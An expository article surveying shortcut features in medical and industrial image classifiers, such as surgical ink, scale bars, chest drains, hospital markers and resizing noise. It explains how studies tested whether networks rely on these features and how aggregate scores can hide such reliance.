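# Finding shortcut features in medical and industrial image classifiers through internal inspection

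## What a shortcut feature is and why a good test score can hide it

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a few categories, such as chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, or photographs of sound or cracked metal parts. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their sorting rule from thousands of labelled examples instead of having a person write it. The learned rule may differ from the one the makers intended. For example, it may depend on ink that a doctor has drawn around a mole, or on the drain that a surgeon has already put into the chest of a patient with a collapsed lung. Researchers call these shortcut features. They are easy to miss because a classifier that uses them can do very well on the standard tests.

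### From picture to score

Developers usually divide their labelled images into three sets, as Zech, Badgeley and colleagues explain in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They train the network on a training set, choose settings with a tuning set, and compute the final score on a test set of unseen images. For each training image, the network produces a number between 0 and 1. A formula called the loss measures how far these numbers are from the correct labels, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss. The pneumonia network in that study had almost seven million weights. The loss contains nothing about lungs or bacteria, so the network can learn any pattern in the pixels that brings its output closer to the labels.

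An image classifier passes a picture through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer below into new numbers. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for one image. A component is any part of the network that an investigator can examine separately. It can be a single neuron, which contributes one number, an attention head, which carries information between regions of the image in newer networks, or a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted mix of many neurons. A more recent kind of component is the sparse feature. Researchers get sparse features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a few active features out of a long list. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used a list of 12,288 features, with 64 active at a time, for X-rays of collapsed lungs.

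Three measures recur in this field. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of healthy images that it clears. Both depend on the threshold the user sets for flagging an image. The AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scoring has an expected AUC of 0.5.

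### Two conditions

A shortcut feature is one that predicts the label in the training data and affects the classifier's output, even though it is not the evidence that the task is about. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines shortcuts more formally. It divides the features of an image into those relevant to the task and the rest, and calls any correlation between the label and the rest "spurious". A shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. An archive can therefore contain many spurious correlations while a classifier trained on it has no shortcut.

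Many shortcut features are artifacts, which are things added to the image when the case was recorded or handled, such as ink, a ruler, a text stamp or compression noise. But an artifact is harmless if the classifier ignores it, and some possible shortcuts are not artifacts. For example, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which models predicted patients' race from medical images in which human experts could see no sign of it.

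A random split gives the test set the same accidental regularities as the training set, so the test score can't reveal whether a network relies on them. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons always in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, where a rule based on position scores as well as one based on shape. When the shapes changed places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned position rather than shape. Shortcut learning therefore differs from overfitting, in which a network fits peculiarities of its training images and then does badly on the test set.

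Training may even favour the wrong rule. According to *Navigating Shortcuts*, networks tend to learn the simpler pattern, and they rely more on the spurious feature when it is less noisy than the relevant one. For example, a printed letter in the corner of an X-ray looks much the same every time, while the appearance of pneumonia varies.

The phenomenon is also named after Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany in the early twentieth century for tapping out answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed Hans cards with numbers on them and reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse got 98% right when the questioner knew the number and 8% when nobody present did. With large blinders on, Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He was responding to a tiny, involuntary movement of the questioner's head when the count was complete.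 Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply the name to a classifier that had won a well-known image-recognition competition and that recognised horses by a copyright mark on the photographs. The organisers and contestants had overlooked the mark for years.

### Two hospitals and a tag

Suppose two hospitals send 500 chest X-rays each. Hospital A treats serious cases, and 400 of its images show the disease, compared with 50 of hospital B's. Hospital A prints a small tag in the corner of its images. A very crude rule would call an image diseased if it has the tag and healthy otherwise.

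| Images | Diseased | Correct answers | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals, 1,000 | 450 | 850 | 89% | 82% | 0.85 |
| Hospital A, 500 | 400 | 400 | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Hospital B, 500 | 50 | 450 | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |

The rule gives every patient at the same hospital the same answer, so within either hospital it cannot tell sick patients from healthy ones. It still looks like a decent diagnostic test on the pooled images, and its accuracy is high even in the separate rows (80% and 90%), because most patients at A are ill and most at B are not. At a third hospital, whose images carry no tag, the rule finds no disease.

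A real network would probably combine the tag with what it detects in the lungs. The odds of disease are 4 to 1 at hospital A and 1 to 9 at hospital B, a 36-fold difference, and a network that can tell the hospitals apart lowers its loss by building that factor into its output. This is statistically correct for these 1,000 images. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, argue that shortcut learning in general works this way: ordinary training fits the classifier to each group's own disease rate, so once the rates no longer differ, it is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other.

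Something close to the example has happened. Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both collections reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Networks trained and tested at a single hospital scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH. Pooling therefore barely changed how well a network picked out the sick patients within a hospital, and the 0.931 came from comparisons between images from different hospitals. On images from a third source, in Indiana, the pooled network scored 0.815.

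Pneumonia at Mount Sinai may simply have been more severe and easier to see, so the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the disease was distributed between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 at those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the two scores moved in opposite directions, as one would expect if the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

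### Confounders, leakage and indirect signs

In the example, the hospital is a confounder, a factor that links the feature and the label by influencing both. It determines whether an image has a tag and, through the patients it admits, how likely the image is to show disease. Confounding comes from how the data arose, while a shortcut is a feature that a classifier relies on. Some machine-learning papers use the two terms interchangeably, but *Navigating Shortcuts* advises against this. A shortcut can also exist without a confounder. For example, a chest drain is a consequence of the diagnosis, so no third factor has to link them.

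A network trained on confounded data may or may not use the confounding variables to make its predictions. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network that detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When they matched test patients with and without fractures on traits such as age and recent falls, and on hospital variables such as scanner and department, the AUC dropped to 0.52, about chance. They tested another group's fracture detector the same way, with fewer variables available for matching, and its AUC stayed at 0.99.

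Data leakage is a flaw in the test in which information from the test set gets into training, typically because images of the same patient end up in both sets. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, isolated the effect by randomly labelling 200 people "Alzheimer's" or "healthy", so that there was nothing to learn. Networks scored about 50% when the data was split by person, but about 96% when it was split by slice, presumably because slices from one brain, which now appeared in both sets, are so similar. Splitting by patient prevents this leakage, but a model that relies on a shortcut can still score well, because the shortcut works just as well on new patients from the same hospitals.

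*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) defines leakage broadly enough to include spurious relationships that arise from data collection, so hospital A's tag would count as leakage. The narrower sense is more useful for an audit because it separates two problems that need different remedies, and one dataset can need both. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (Duong, Maswita and colleagues, 2026) examined a popular collection of brain scans whose curator had announced the removal of duplicates, and found that 79% of the test images had a copy in the training set. The scans without tumours also came from one source collection, while most of the scans with tumours came from another. Removing every duplicate would not remove this difference in source.

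Legitimate indirect signs of disease are the hardest features to distinguish from shortcuts. For example, air trapped around a collapsed lung can push the windpipe to one side, and a radiologist can legitimately use that displacement as evidence of the collapse. The displaced windpipe and a chest drain are both separate from the collapse itself, but the disease produces the displacement whether or not anyone has recognised it, whereas the drain appears only after someone has. It helps to ask whether the feature would be in the image if no one had yet suspected the disease.

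### The ruler and the portable scanner

If a dermatologist lays a ruler beside moles that look worrying, the ruler predicts cancer because the dermatologist is competent. A classifier that responds to rulers will keep doing well in any clinic with the same habit. The ruler is still a shortcut, because the task is to judge the mole and the ruler reflects someone else's judgement. A mole that nobody has worried about yet has no ruler beside it, so the classifier lacks this cue where a second opinion would be most useful.

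Portable X-ray machines raise the same difficulty in a less obvious form. Staff bring them to patients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so pneumonia really is more likely when an image was taken at the bedside. Zech and colleagues warn that models exploiting common medical practice of this kind "may even generalize well" and yet be of little clinical use. Here the two-condition definition differs from that of Geirhos and colleagues, who count a rule as a shortcut if it fails when conditions change. A rule based on bedside scanners might keep working in every hospital, in which case their definition would not count it as a shortcut.

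Whether the type of scanner is a shortcut depends on what the hospital wants to know. It is fair evidence of how likely a patient is to have pneumonia, all things considered, and a system could take it openly as a separate input. It is a shortcut if the hospital wants to know whether the lungs in the image show pneumonia. A doctor who already knows that the patient is bedridden, and then reads a score already influenced by that fact, counts it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated such double counting for hip fractures. Adding patient data to a finished image score gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that weighed everything together. The drop was small, but a doctor would have no way to know the size of the error for a particular patient.

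### Represented, and relied on

An audit of a suspected shortcut feature has to test for both encoding and reliance. A network encodes a feature if its activations contain information about it, and relies on the feature if changing that feature alone changes the output.

Classifiers often encode a feature, but that alone is weak evidence that they rely on it. When Badgeley and colleagues fed hip X-rays to a network trained only on everyday photographs, and not yet to detect fractures, the scanner model was the largest source of variation in its activations. Testing for reliance requires different evidence. In the two-hospital example, an auditor could paste hospital A's tag onto an image from hospital B without changing any other pixels. The crude rule's output would change from healthy to diseased, while the output of a classifier that encoded the tag but used only the lungs for its diagnosis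 would stay the same.

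## Documented shortcuts in medical images

Researchers have tested whether classifiers rely on surgical ink, scale bars and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray by comparing images of the same patient that differ only in the artifact. These experiments are the firmest evidence of shortcut reliance in medical imaging. The evidence about chest drains, hospital tokens and the radiology model PubMedCLIP is less direct, because most of it compares images of different patients, some with the artifact and some without, and these patients can differ in other ways too. Many of the best-known cases date from 2018 to 2021 and use networks that are now old, though some of the datasets are still in use.

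### Ink and scale bars

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with a violet pen before cutting it out. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of how this ink affects a melanoma classifier. The classifier had European approval as a medical device and was trained on more than 120,000 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without ink. They also cropped the ink out of the marked photographs.

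| Version of the 130 lesions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Benign moles flagged, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink raised the network's false positive rate on benign moles by 38 percentage points. It also led the network to flag the one melanoma it had missed, so ink seems to have raised the scores of benign and malignant lesions alike. That would explain why the AUC fell so little, since raising every lesion's score by a similar amount leaves the ranking mostly intact. If a clinic marked only some of its moles, the ranking could be worse, with inked benign moles placed above unmarked melanomas.

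The cropped images produced only 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for the unmarked photographs. Removing ink cannot explain this difference, because the unmarked photographs had no ink. Cropping also removes the surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the picture, and either change may have reduced the false alarms. Therefore, only the comparison between marked and unmarked photographs isolates the effect of the ink.

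Dermatoscope images often include a scale bar, whose design depends on the manufacturer. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added six such bars to images of 130 lesions (107 moles and 23 melanomas), leaving the rest of each image unchanged. They tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial product, which had a specificity of 87.9% without a bar. Two of the bars did not significantly change its specificity, but the other four cut it to between 43.9% and 0%. At 0%, the network flagged every benign mole. None of the bars significantly changed sensitivity.

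Two bars also lowered the AUC significantly, from 0.953 to 0.848 and 0.520. So at least two of the four harmful bars had no significant effect on the ranking, and an audit based only on the AUC would have missed them.

Both experiments prove that the output depends on the artifact. To be shortcut features in the full sense, ink and scale bars would also have to predict melanoma in the training data. The 2019 paper suggests only that melanomas in the training set may have had ink beside them more often than benign moles did. But an object that was rare or absent in the training data can also push a network's output in an arbitrary direction, and the large differences between manufacturers' bars are consistent with either explanation. The remedy for clinics is the same in both cases, and both papers advise keeping the artifact out of images meant for a network. The distinction matters more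 to developers, because a learned association calls for training data in which benign moles have ink as often as melanomas do, whereas unfamiliarity might only call for more examples of each bar.

### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. A network can therefore use the drain as a clue only after someone has diagnosed the condition.

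Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this problem by examining the mistakes of a copy of CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on the NIH's public ChestX-ray14 dataset. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The researchers then checked the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains and found them in 80%. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall score therefore mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated. These patients are usually out of danger, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

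A difference in performance between subgroups does not prove that a classifier relies on a shortcut, because one subgroup may be harder to classify. In an example from the same paper that involves no artifact, a hip-fracture detector found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Drained pneumothoraces might likewise be larger than undrained ones, and so easier to see.

ChestX-ray14's labels come from radiologists' written reports, and nobody verified them image by image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the dataset includes positive labels on images taken after treatment. If the lung has already re-expanded, the drain may be the clearest visible feature associated with the label "pneumothorax", and training would reward a network for detecting it.

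In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) checked whether the size of the pneumothorax explains the difference. They ran CheXNet on 6,258 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a Munich hospital. For each image, trained medical students had recorded whether there was a pneumothorax, the width of the gap between lung and chest wall, and whether there was a chest tube. A radiology resident reviewed the doubtful cases. Of the patients with a pneumothorax, 73% had a tube, compared with 13% of those without. Because both gap width and tubes were recorded, the researchers could compare how each affected the classifier.

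| Patients with a pneumothorax | Patients without | AUC across three size classes |
|---|---|---|
| With a tube | Without a tube | 0.801 to 0.875 |
| All | All | 0.722 to 0.818 |
| Without a tube | With a tube | 0.483 to 0.593 |

If the network had ignored tubes, the three rows should have been similar. In the last row it did little better than guessing, which suggests that a tube in a patient without a pneumothorax raised the score about as much as a real pneumothorax did. Size made little difference in that row, where the AUC was 0.550 for the largest pneumothoraces, those with gaps over 2 cm. Tubes were about equally common across size classes in this hospital, with 72% to 76% of patients in each class having one.

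This evidence is strong but circumstantial, because nobody erased the tube from an image to see whether the score changed. Patients who have a tube but no pneumothorax are often seriously ill, and something else in their X-rays might have raised the score.

Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on 563 emergency unit X-rays of upright patients with no tubes or other foreign material in the chest. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.719, well below the 0.889 in the original publication. On the same images, the pooled judgement of radiology residents reached 0.964, and that of residents from other specialties 0.837. A pneumothorax detector would be most useful in an emergency unit, where patients have usually not had a drain inserted yet.

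The drain problem persisted after CheXNet. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that pneumothorax classifiers gave consistently higher scores to images with a drain in two large public collections, for both men and women, and for patients with and without a pneumothorax. Comparing patients with the same diagnosis removes one objection to the earlier studies, although the comparison is still between different people. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure* (2026) uses ChestX-ray14 to test models that answer written questions about images. To allow for possible errors in its labels, the paper repeats its main experiment on SIIM-ACR Pneumothorax, in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax pixel by pixel.

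Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found an early hint that a network's activations can point to such a problem. They used a standard clustering algorithm to group all the pneumothorax images in the test set by their activations just before the network's final output. In the group with many errors, 17% of the images had a drain, compared with 84% in the group with few. The algorithm had no information about drains, but a person had to look at the images to see what separated the groups. The method was much less useful on a collection of bone X-rays, where the groups hardly differed in the features the researchers were looking for. More recent work has instead used sparse features to examine a classifier confounded by drains.

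### Hospital tokens

Real X-rays often have tags like the one in the two-hospital example. Technicians place a small metal letter in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of these letters differs between hospitals. To test how easily a network could tell where an image came from, Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 images from Mount Sinai.

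Heatmaps of this network highlighted the tokens, but the network could identify the hospital without them. Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into 49 regions and examined the evidence from each. On average, about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suspect that the network detected subtle differences in how hospitals take, process or compress their images. Covering the tokens would therefore have left most of the information about the hospital in place.

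The same thing happened inside a single hospital. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without one error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so the department was also a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. Developing a classifier for just one hospital therefore does not remove the problem.

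Training a network to identify the hospital shows only that the images contain that information. The evidence that the pneumonia classifiers used it comes from the experiment with artificial disease rates. Zech and colleagues also ran this experiment in the opposite direction, with pneumonia in 9.9% of the NIH patients and 0.1% of those at Mount Sinai. Again, the larger difference in disease rates raised the AUC at those two hospitals, to 0.849, and lowered it in Indiana, to 0.683. More visible pneumonia at Mount Sinai can't explain the results in both directions. There is therefore good evidence that the classifiers relied on the hospital of origin, but not that they relied on the metal token in particular. Testing that would have required moving or erasing the token and measuring the change in the pneumonia score.

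One follow-up, *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), changed the network instead of the images. It describes a pneumonia classifier penalised during training for responding to the view position, meaning whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. Bedside images usually use the front-to-back view, so the view is a clue to how ill the patient is. The penalised classifier did better on X-rays from outside hospitals than an ordinarily trained one. This is consistent with the ordinary classifier having used the view, although an extra constraint during training may also help for other reasons.

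### X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic

In 2020 many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. X-rays of infected patients were scarce, so the groups often took positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any visible difference between the two sources then predicted the diagnosis. One such difference was age. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most of the published papers used negative images from a collection of X-rays of children between one and five years old, so a network could do well by telling small children from adults.

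DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind, using 408 X-rays from journal figures and websites as positives and the 112,120 images of ChestX-ray14 as negatives. Their network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They then trained a network on the Spanish images, hoping that positives and negatives from a single region would have fewer accidental differences, but this network also did much worse on images from elsewhere.

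The researchers also considered whether something other than shortcuts explained the drop in performance on outside images. Two simpler models did no better on those images, which suggests that the large network's flexibility was not the cause. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted as positive only the X-rays in which a radiologist had seen evidence of COVID-19. They checked this because the Spanish patients' labels came from laboratory tests, so those patients might have had the disease without visible signs in their lungs.

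Heatmaps had highlighted the side markers, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a network, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. They also moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tend to be in the positive images, and the odds rose about 700-fold.

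These figures come from individual images, so they are not estimates of the average effect. But they establish that the network relied on the markers in those images. Neither the heatmaps nor the poor results in Spain could have established this alone.

The study also casts doubt on testing at another hospital as a safeguard. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the view position, and these also worked well on outside images. A COVID-19 classifier that used either feature as a shortcut might therefore keep its score at a new hospital if the feature was also associated with the disease there. The researchers conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. This is a judgement, because they could measure the half of the performance that disappeared in Spain but not how much of the remaining half came from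 shortcuts that worked in both places.

Later work suggests that careful data collection helps avoid shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of image difference, such as sharpness or contrast. If a "detective" can separate a collection's positive images from its negative ones, that difference predicts the label in that collection. The detectives detected differences in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Because this method tests the data rather than a finished classifier, a positive result shows that a shortcut is available but not whether a particular network uses it.

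A COVID-19 classifier can perform worse on new X-rays even when they come from the same institution as its training images. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on test patients from the original collection and 0.67 on the institution's second collection, which extended almost a year further into the pandemic. Shortcuts may explain the drop, but so may changes in the patients or the disease.

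### PubMedCLIP and text on X-rays

A developer can also inherit a shortcut from someone else's model. Many medical classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from many images. The developer feeds X-rays into it and trains only a small classifier on the resulting activations. PubMedCLIP, one such model, learned by matching radiology images with their captions. Text inside an image can help with that matching even when it has nothing to do with the disease.

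Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP. All their positive X-rays came from the web collection that DeGrave and colleagues had used. The negatives were 193 images from that collection and 2,597 from the NIH. Sensitivity and specificity averaged 88.6% on the test set, but the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images from the web collection while classifying every NIH image correctly.

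To find out why, the researchers used a heatmap that shows which pairs of regions, one from each of two images, make PubMedCLIP's representations of the images similar. For X-rays of COVID-19 patients, the similarity came largely from text-like annotations that appeared in both images. Ordinary heatmaps of the finished classifier also highlighted annotations, which in negative images were typically in the upper right corner. Kauffmann and colleagues infer that the negative images from the web lacked the annotations typical of NIH images, so the classifier had little evidence for labeling them healthy.

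This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentages suggest. The test set contained 25 negative images from the web collection, so the 40% is ten X-rays, and the true rate could easily be between 20% and 60%. Those images may also have been harder to classify for medical reasons, such as other lung diseases. Above all, the researchers did not remove the text from the X-rays to see whether the answers changed.

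The researchers did run such an experiment on ordinary photographs. In a standard image collection, pictures of garbage trucks often have a text logo in one corner. The researchers added a similar logo to test photographs of various trucks and tested classifiers built on several foundation models. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% with CLIP, the general-purpose model from which PubMedCLIP was adapted, but hardly changed with two models trained on images without captions. This supports the idea that learning from captions makes a model sensitive to text, but it doesn't show how much the annotations mattered for the X-rays.

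### Properties of the whole image

Unlike ink, tubes and letters, some differences between images affect the whole picture and may be invisible. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) examined such differences by planting shortcuts. The researchers used MRI scans from more than 900 breast cancer patients at one university hospital. In each experiment, they trained two common types of network to tell slices with a tumour from slices without one. In one, all the tumour slices in the training and tuning sets came from scanners with a 1.5-tesla magnetic field, and all the tumour-free slices came from 3-tesla scanners. The test set consisted of randomly chosen patients and did not have this pattern. In other experiments, the researchers tied the label to the patient's ethnicity, menopause status or type of surgery, or to whether the image was upside down.

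| Feature tied to the label | Accuracy on tuning set | Accuracy on test set |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75–76% | 77–81% |
| Field strength | 99% | 52–55% |
| Vertical orientation | 100% | 52% |
| Ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
| Menopause status | 71–85% | 69–71% |
| Type of surgery | 70–75% | 74–77% |

When field strength or orientation was available as a clue, the networks learned almost nothing useful about tumours, although every positive training image contained one. They classified images from 1.5-tesla scanners as having a tumour and images from 3-tesla scanners as having none. Ten repetitions with different patients gave nearly the same result. Won and colleagues report that a person cannot tell the two kinds of scan apart by eye.

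The patient characteristics lowered test accuracy much less. Ethnicity and menopause status lowered it somewhat, and the type of surgery lowered it little or not at all. The ethnicity experiment's lower score is unlikely to be due to its small training set of 200 patients, because networks trained on 150 patients without any planted feature still reached 77% to 79%. A more likely reason for the smaller effect of patient characteristics is that a patient's ethnicity or future surgery is much harder to read from a slice than field strength or orientation. This fits the general tendency of networks to learn the simpler pattern.

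Won and colleagues controlled the training data, so there is little doubt about what caused the failures. But they tied each feature to the label without exception. Few real archives have a correlation that strong, though the early COVID-19 collections came close. Mount Sinai and the NIH, by contrast, each had patients with and without pneumonia, and the network still learned something about the lungs. *SpurBreast* is therefore better evidence of what networks do when a feature predicts the label perfectly than of a fault in any classifier that hospitals use.

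Won and colleagues could look for these shortcuts because the hospital had recorded more than 100 facts about the patients, scanners and images. Many archives contain far less. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the standard method, which compares a classifier's performance across recorded attributes, misses failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image signal. Zech and colleagues noticed one such property, the reversed black and white in Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays, only when they went through the images by hand.

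## Documented shortcuts in industrial inspection

There is less public evidence of shortcuts in factory inspection than in medicine, and most of it comes from public benchmark datasets. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) bases its recommended audit procedure on two benchmarks, one of product photographs and one of semiconductor test maps. In *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) describe a rarer case from a working production line, in which a classifier of metal castings used letters that differed between moulds. They left out the images of the letters for confidentiality.

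### Learning from good parts only

Most factories have many images of good parts and very few of defective ones. In the circuit-board data used in *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023), about 0.4% of some 6 million pins had a defect label, and the visual inspector agreed with only about 4% of those labels, which leaves roughly one confirmed defect per 6,000 pins. Classifiers built on a foundation model such as CLIP can work with 50 to 100 images each of good and defective products, but Megahed and Chen (2026) point out in *Beyond CLIP* that even 50 defective images can be hard to collect if a process rarely fails or produces few items.

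Many inspection systems use anomaly detection. As *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) explains, such a system learns what normal samples look like and flags deviations from them, so it doesn't need labelled examples of every defect. It gives each new image an anomaly score, and the factory rejects parts that score above a threshold.

When the training data has no defect labels, a shortcut cannot be defined as a feature that predicts them. For an anomaly detector, a shortcut is instead an irrelevant property of the image that raises or lowers the anomaly score. It may cause the detector to reject a good part, which someone will probably notice. It may also help push a defective part's score over the threshold. The detector then correctly rejects the part, and the problem appears only when the irrelevant property changes.

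Mezher and Marble (2023), in *A Novel Strategy for Improving Robustness in Computer Vision Manufacturing Defect Detection*, explain why factory data makes shortcuts likely. The images show nearly identical parts against the same background, and the few defects are often of the same type or in the same place. A network can fit such images without learning what a scratch looks like in general. The lack of variety also makes a finished system hard to check, because the factory has no images of defects that have not happened yet.

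### D2Neighbors and the resizing experiment

Kauffmann and colleagues report the best-controlled experiment in the same 2024 preprint as the PubMedCLIP result. They used MVTec-AD, a benchmark with 15 categories of products and materials. Each category has a training set of defect-free images and a test set of images with and without defects.

Their detector, D2Neighbors, compares a new image x with the N defect-free training images u₁, u₂, and so on:

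score(x) = −(1/γ) · ln [ (1/N) · Σⱼ exp(−γ · ‖x − uⱼ‖²) ]

The term ‖x − uⱼ‖² is the squared distance between two images, which the detector computes by subtracting one from the other value by value, squaring the differences and adding them up. The rest of the formula takes a "soft minimum" of these distances. The score is close to the distance to the most similar training image when γ is large, and close to the average distance when γ is small.

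A weakness of this sum is that faint noise across the whole image can add more to it than a small defect does. The researchers shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so a comparison involves 150,528 values on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a defect covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of their values by 0.5. It adds 300 to the squared distance. If noise also makes the two images differ by 0.05 everywhere, that adds about 376.

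D2Neighbors nevertheless performed well in the bottle, capsule, pill, toothbrush and wood categories, with an average F1 score of 0.92. The F1 score combines the share of rejected parts that are defective with the share of defective parts that the detector rejects, and it is high only if both are high.

To find out what the scores depended on, Kauffmann and colleagues first used relevance propagation, which divides a model's output among the pixels of the image. Most of the anomaly score came from pixels in the actual defects, but a considerable part came from irrelevant background. They then divided the score by frequency as well. Any image is a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns, from broad gradients (low frequencies) to very fine ripples (high frequencies). The researchers inserted a step that converts the image into these weights and back again before it reaches the detector. This changes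 nothing in the score, but it makes it possible to calculate how much each frequency contributes. For a squared distance the division is exact:

‖x − u‖² = Σₖ (vₖ · (x − u))²

Here vₖ is the k-th wave pattern, and each term in the sum is one frequency's contribution. The real defects showed up mostly in the middle frequencies. In the high frequencies, the detector responded to the rim of the bottle, the text on the capsule, specks on the pill, the stripes in the wood and the individual bristles of the toothbrush, none of which is normally a defect.

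This suggested that the detector would be sensitive to anything that altered fine detail. The researchers tested this by changing only the software that shrinks the images. The original method, nearest-neighbour resizing, copies one original pixel for each new one and skips the pixels in between, which leaves a lot of speckle. The replacement uses antialiasing, which smooths the image as it is shrunk. The detector's training images stayed the same. The table gives the F1 scores of D2Neighbors and of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector.

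| Detector and resizing method | Bottle | Capsule | Pill | Toothbrush | Wood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, original | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, smoothed | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| PatchCore, original | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| PatchCore, smoothed | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The share of defective parts that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the new images were better quality. The made-up example shows how this can happen. With the original resizing, a good part scores about 376 and a defective one 676, so a threshold of 526 separates them. If smoothing removes the noise from new images while the stored training images keep theirs, the noise might contribute only half as much to the score, 188 instead of 376. The defective part then scores 488, which is below the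 threshold, so the factory ships it.

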